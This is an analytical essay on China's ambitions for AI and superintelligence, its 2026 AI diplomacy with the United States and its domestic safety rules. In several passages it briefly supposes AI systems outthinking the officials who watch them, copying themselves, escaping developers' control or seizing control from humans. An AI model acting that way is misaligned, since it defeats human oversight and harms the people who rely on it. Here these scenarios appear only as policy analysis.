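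Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue in their letter that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually prefers when it attacks Washington. *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus*, a 2026 essay by Hass, gives an example from December 2025, when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "a certain major power" of using might to wreck universal principles.

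Hass also reports that references to "American decline" in official Chinese news have fallen sharply, although most Chinese observers still believe America is in relative decline. He suspects that Beijing toned down these references to avoid provoking Trump. If he is right, how often official news uses a phrase can depend more on this year's diplomacy than on the Party's aims.

The critics also want more attention to what China does. According to Pearls and Irritations, Doshi's letter accuses the article of selecting evidence so as to treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The letters by Doshi and colleagues also argue that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, it takes more risks as its forces improve, and that the article neglects China's clashes with its neighbours.

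Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu makes a similar case in Asia Times. He accepts that most of China's territorial claims are old, though he thinks China has added small ones, notably in Bhutan. But he argues that China could only print its claims on maps when it was poor, and under Xi it enforces them with artificial islands, patrol ships and pressure on Taiwan. Kang and his co-authors find no evidence that China threatens the existence of countries whose territory it doesn't claim. Roy replies that this does little to reassure Taiwan, and that most neighbours worry less about conquest than about Beijing gaining a veto over their policies.

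Roy and the letter writers have the stronger argument about Asia, because China's conduct there is hard to explain if it is content with the status quo. Kang and his co-authors are more persuasive about the rest of the world, where China's spending does not suggest a bid for domination. Hass finds that China's foreign aid has stayed fairly flat while America cut its own, and that Chinese state banks are lending much less for Belt and Road projects. In his view, Beijing wants to design a new political order but doesn't want to fight for supremacy or take on the burdens of being the only leader. The American Security Project's *China's Leadership Ambitions Depend on America's Retreat* similarly reads a recent Chinese white paper as a vision of "Chinese-led multipolarity", a world with several strong powers in which China has the most influence.

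### Even Doshi stops short of decisive strategic advantage

If Doshi is completely right, the Party wants the first four aims on the scale, up to leading influence over world rules. At the global level, he expects "partial hegemony" in much of the developing world, which might gradually spread to industrial countries. He defines his subject as how a rising power displaces a leading one "short of war". The United States would lose its Asian allies and its financial privileges but remain independent. It would presumably also keep its nuclear weapons, so Beijing could not dictate to it.

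AI has a small part in this plan. Doshi mentions it alongside quantum computing as a technology in which China wants to lead the "fourth industrial revolution". He wrote before ChatGPT and might give AI more space now, but his argument doesn't depend on AGI. The strategy he describes runs from 1989 to 2049 and relies on trade, ships, loans and diplomacy. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the outcome by 2030 would have little reason to follow such a long timetable.

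Doshi also quotes Lee Kuan Yew, the founder of modern Singapore, who knew China's top leaders personally. Lee was certain they were serious about making China number one in Asia and, in time, the world. But he thought China might be willing to share the century with the United States as "co-equals".

### Would China's aims grow with its power?

A country's present aims may be a poor guide to what it would do with an overwhelming lead. Leaders rarely plan for power they don't expect to have, so a Party that wants only Taiwan and respect today might want much more if nobody could stop it. This is the best reason to worry about Chinese superintelligence even if Kang and his co-authors are right about everything else.

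Recent history gives the argument some support. In Doshi's account, Beijing's strategy expanded each time America looked weaker. According to Lawfare's review of his book, China opened its first official overseas base, in Djibouti, after years of building ships suited to projecting power. Other countries have behaved the same way. The United States kept few troops abroad in the 1930s, but once it was strong enough, after 1945, it stationed them permanently in Germany and Japan.

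China's economy has grown fourteenfold since 2000, yet China has not claimed Vietnam or Korea. This is evidence against the view that a more powerful China would seek domination. The political scientist Taylor Fravel also found in 2005 that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, and had often accepted less than half of the contested land. But neither finding shows how China would behave without the risk of American retaliation, because it has always faced that risk.

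The argument also applies to every other great power. John Mearsheimer, the best-known theorist of this school, holds that great powers can never be sure of each other's intentions and so seek as much power as they can get. He considers global hegemony practically impossible unless one state achieves clear nuclear superiority, so superintelligence would have to provide that superiority to make hegemony feasible. The United States has far more computing power than China and is closer to any such advantage, so an analyst in Beijing could make the same argument about Washington and would have more reason to think the danger is near.

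Political systems make some difference. An American president faces courts, elections and a free press, whereas Xi has removed the term limit on his presidency. A Chinese leader with an overwhelming lead would therefore have fewer people to restrain him. But American institutions were not designed for a president with superintelligence, and they might not restrain one for long.

Present intentions still matter, because a country that isn't seeking a decisive strategic advantage is less likely to get one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government seeking the advantage has a 10% chance of getting it and, if it succeeds, a 90% chance of using it to dominate others. A government with modest aims might have a 2% chance of getting it, perhaps by luck, and then a 40% chance of being tempted to dominate others.

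Seeking it: 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%

Not seeking it: 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%

The second figure is above zero, so other countries could reasonably want safeguards against any state obtaining such a lead. But it is much smaller than the first, so it would be a mistake to treat a country that might be tempted as if it were already trying.

### Regime security and superintelligence

Doshi and Kang agree that the Party cares intensely about staying in power, but it is less obvious whether a party with that priority would want superintelligence.

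The Party has good reasons to fear superintelligent AI. Political scientists describe a "guardianship dilemma", in which an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. The Party has responded by putting political commissars in every unit and purging generals whose loyalty it doubts. Neither method would work on a system that could outthink every official assigned to watch it. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could threaten the Party's leaders, because the company, ministry or general controlling it could become more powerful than the Politburo. Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control is consistent with this fear, although leaders without the Party's worries have made the same demand.

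The Party also has a strong reason to want advanced AI. Every dictatorship depends on large numbers of soldiers, police officers and clerks, who may one day refuse to obey. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup to save the Soviet system. It collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Xi has told officials to study the Soviet collapse, and according to leaked notes of a 2012 speech, he complained that nobody had been man enough to resist it. AI that could do the work of the police and the army would remove the Party's dependence on people who might disobey. It could also read every message in the country for signs of dissent, and it might keep the Party in power permanently.

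That would be terrible for people in China, but it is only the first aim on the scale. Surveillance needs much less than superintelligence, and permanent rule at home doesn't require the power to disarm other countries. Insecurity at home also doesn't necessarily make a government more aggressive. Roy argues that Mao Zedong entered the Korean War in 1950 partly because he feared for the new regime's survival with an American ally on its border. But Fravel found that trouble at home more often led China to compromise over territory, because its leaders wanted their neighbours' help, or at least quiet borders, while they dealt with unrest.

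The most dangerous way regime security could drive an AI race is through the Party's fear of the United States. Doshi finds that the Party came to see America as its main adversary after Tiananmen, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, and Hass quotes Chinese scholars who still call it China's "top strategic threat". Chinese leaders who read that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for an "eternal 1991" could reasonably conclude that the United States would use superintelligence to end their rule. They might then decide to build their own despite the risks, even if their ambitions abroad were limited.

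For that purpose, China would need enough AI to protect its networks and nuclear forces, which is much less than it would need to overcome those of the United States. It would have to go further only if its leaders decided that they could never be safe while a strong rival existed. They have lived with one since 1949, and their nuclear build-up suggests that they expect deterrence to keep working. They could also try to reduce the danger by negotiating limits on superintelligence with Washington, which would especially appeal to the country that is behind.

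## China's AI diplomacy and the 2026 talks with the United States

Chinese leaders tell foreign audiences that AI should benefit everyone and stay under human control. They have proposed global rules for AI since 2023, founded an international organisation in July 2026 and discussed AI with Donald Trump at three summits that year. A government that secretly wanted superintelligence for itself could say the same things, so China's promises are weaker evidence of its aims than any concessions it has made.

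### Proposals for the world

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on his Belt and Road programme. He called on countries to test AI systems, grade them by risk and keep them under human control, and on major powers to be prudent about military uses. He also opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to American chip controls. Two weeks later China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

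Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points are about spreading AI through infrastructure, shared data, open-source software, common standards and help for developing countries. The point on safety calls for assessing risks, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies, but sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become. In his speech, Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

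China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement a year later, on 16 July 2026, and chose Shanghai as the headquarters. Iran, Vietnam and six other countries signed two weeks later. Xi had announced the body in July, and by November it had 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so, and Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Chinese foreign ministry was still describing the organisation as in preparation.

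António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But *Waico*, a commentary in The Business Times, points out that no G7 or EU member was among the first 29 signatories. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that in November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join. Washington is unlikely to accept, since Trump is promoting a rival arrangement, Pax Silica, to keep supply chains for AI and chips secure from China.

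WAICO's declared aims are to widen access to AI, share experience and promote safe uses. They do not include inspecting laboratories or limiting the training of frontier models. Such limits would mostly constrain Chinese companies, because no other member has a comparable AI industry. The practical help is also modest. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or about 1,000 a year.

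WAICO is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants more say over global AI rules and more foreign users of Chinese technology, both of which are part of the aim of leading in AI. Teaching Ethiopian officials to use Chinese models would not help or hinder a secret project to build superintelligence.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

The clearest result of the first summit, held in Beijing in May 2026, was a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the May and September meetings together also produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. The details of that agreement came in September.

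Teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", wording that in diplomacy usually allows for some disagreement. At the consultations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

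At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. He wanted them to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also said they should use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other. That would suit China well, because the United States guards against China in AI mainly by withholding chips.

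The White House published its results late the next day. Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they included the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with "the next meeting by November". The word "next" suggests that the Americans counted the September consultations as the first meeting. Nobody explained which incidents would qualify for the channel. For example, if an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American power station, it was unclear whether Beijing would have to report it, how soon, or in how much detail.

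It is also unclear whether the dialogue met on time. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent telling a New York audience on 10 November that the two countries had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), and said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the talks. Neither government appears to have announced a session by the end of November, though officials could have met privately. The Board of Trade, by contrast, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it within a week. The Board had a four-month head start, and tariffs are much more familiar to both bureaucracies.

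### The dispute over "super intelligence"

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying the next day that it "respects" and "attaches importance" to his choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump later told reporters that Xi likes the term. Chinese accounts of their next meeting still used "artificial intelligence", and China called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement on the September summit.

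Beijing was probably being polite to a president whose goodwill it needed. Adopting the term would have been awkward, because its literal Chinese translation, 超级智能, already means superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's sense. The State Council would have had to explain why it was applying that word to a policy about farm robots and virtual teachers.

The new name makes news reports easy to misread. Sputnik and News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) both explained "SI" as superintelligence, so their readers could think that the two governments had begun talks about machines far more capable than people. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins", quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), could be misread too. Like the White House's talk of "dominance" in 2025, it may mean only that the country with the best AI industry will come out ahead.

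### Shenzhen and the unwritten agreement

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. In the official Chinese account, summarised by Global Times (2026), Xi wanted closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention the chip rules. Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* suggests this was because Beijing was relying on Xi's rapport with Trump to prevent further restrictions. Two months after the White House announced the incident channel, the two sides had still only agreed "in principle" to explore it, according to the Straits Times.

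After the talks, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The leaders could have put it in writing, since on the same day they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Both governments had also included Xi and Joe Biden's 2024 understanding about human control of nuclear weapons in their written accounts.

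Bessent's wording varied. Later in the interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This promise is much weaker than the first. A general who ordered an attack and then left a swarm of drones to choose its own targets would keep it, because a human launched the operation, but would break the first promise because no human took part in the decisions to kill. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the idea behind the agreement, told VOA that commanders under pressure may simply follow a machine's advice unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

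In September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails on AI, and at the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. After the summit he announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails' content or timing.

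| Subject | Chinese accounts | American accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence (SI) |
| Rivalry | More reasons to cooperate than to compete | America leads and must stay ahead |
| Safety | AI always under human control | "Joint guardrails"; "moderate" regulations |
| Incidents | Closer communication on risks | A direct channel for alerts |
| Military decisions | Nothing in the published accounts of Shenzhen | Humans always involved, according to Bessent |

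A fourth meeting should follow at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). As of early December, the meeting had not taken place. A joint text on military AI, or a list of incidents that the two governments must report, would be the most informative result.

Trump and Bessent talk openly of winning, while Xi talks of sharing and control. The American lead in chips could explain much of this difference, because leaders usually boast when they are ahead and appeal to fairness when they are behind. The speeches are therefore limited evidence that the United States is racing and China is not.

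### Why a country that is behind might want limits

China's interest in AI rules is only partly reassuring. A government that expected to build superintelligence first, and wanted nobody else to have it, would have good reason to avoid agreements that limited its own work. But a government that expected to lose the race would also want rules, if only to hold back the leader while it caught up.

Whether a limit disadvantages China depends on where it is set. Suppose the largest American training run could use 50 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run 10, roughly the ratio of the two countries' known AI computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

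| Limit on training runs | United States gives up | China gives up | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run above 20 units | 30 units | Nothing | 2 to 1, until China reaches 20 |
| No run above 5 units | 45 units | 5 units | None |
| Both stay at their present size | Future growth | Future growth and the chance to catch up | 5 to 1 |

Any Chinese government would welcome the 20-unit limit, even one that sought world domination, so Chinese support for it would not be evidence of Beijing's aims. The 5-unit limit would hurt China, although a government that planned to cheat might accept it if nobody could inspect its data centres. If Beijing agreed to a freeze, that would be strong evidence that it was not trying to reach superintelligence first. A refusal would be weak evidence that it was, because a government with modest aims would also resent being permanently in second place.

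Beijing does not appear to have proposed any of these limits in public. It could accept all of them or none without contradicting its calls for human control. Foreign minister Wang Yi made another such call in October 2026 at a forum based on Xi's Global Governance Initiative, where he also called for a framework with broad international support.

### Commitments that would count

The 1987 arms control treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a standard for comparison. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for years. A state that was only pretending to want limits would have found this hard to do.

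China's record on military AI falls well short of that. In 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition also covered hardly any real weapons, because it required, among other things, that nobody could switch the weapon off. In September 2024 China attended a summit in Seoul where about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI. China did not endorse it, even though it was non-binding. Neither China nor the United States signed a similar declaration in Spain in February 2026.

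The agreement Bessent described would do little to constrain either side even if it were in writing, because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program approved a strike. Inspections would make the promise harder for the PLA to accept, since it wants faster decisions and larger groups of drones. The Pentagon would probably object to them too. Defence chief Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, less than a week after the Washington summit.

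The incident channel would become hard for China to use the first time it had something embarrassing to report. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused. A telephone line for AI could fail in the same way. If Beijing promptly disclosed that a Chinese system had escaped its developers' control, before American intelligence found out, it would be accepting a loss of face for the sake of safety. Washington would have to do the same for the channel to last.

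Bessent blames Chinese models for the AI cyberattacks seen so far, but he gave no evidence for this sweeping claim in the interview. Beijing could also show that it is as worried about misuse as Xi's speeches suggest by stopping companies from releasing the weights of models that are dangerously good at hacking. It would not need a treaty to do this, though the companies would lose users and influence abroad. The commerce ministry's proposed export controls exempt models that are already open.

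The most convincing commitment China could make would be to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. Inspections would expose any secret project to build superintelligence, but also much else that Beijing considers private. The United States has not offered to open its own data centres to Chinese inspectors, so it is not surprising that China has not volunteered.

### Safety rules at home

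China's domestic rules are a better guide to its priorities than its diplomacy, because they impose costs on Chinese companies even when foreigners aren't watching. The binding rules mainly control the content AI produces. In 2024, regulators introduced a technical standard for public chatbots that lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and copyright infringement. Developers must test their chatbots on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. None of the listed risks involves a system deceiving its developers or escaping their control.

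The 2023 rules on generative AI also leave a large gap, because they cover services for the public in China but exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public. A company could therefore train a far more powerful model for its own research without the approval process that delayed Baidu's chatbot. This would be the obvious route for a secret project to build superintelligence, although the exemption was more likely meant to avoid burdening researchers.

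Chinese officials are aware of AI's more extreme dangers. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are voluntary. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed voluntary thresholds beyond which developers should stop or add safeguards. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for closer monitoring of AI's risks but leave the method to later rules.

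Chinese officials raise the same concern at home and abroad, which makes it harder to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. If they cared only about their image, they would have little reason to warn about machines seizing control in a technical framework for Chinese engineers. But although the Party has made companies wait months for permission to release chatbots because of what they might say about subjects such as Tiananmen, up to 2025 it had not published a binding rule that delayed a release because a model might be impossible to control. The State Council's call in October 2026 for stronger assessment of AI risks may lead to such a rule.
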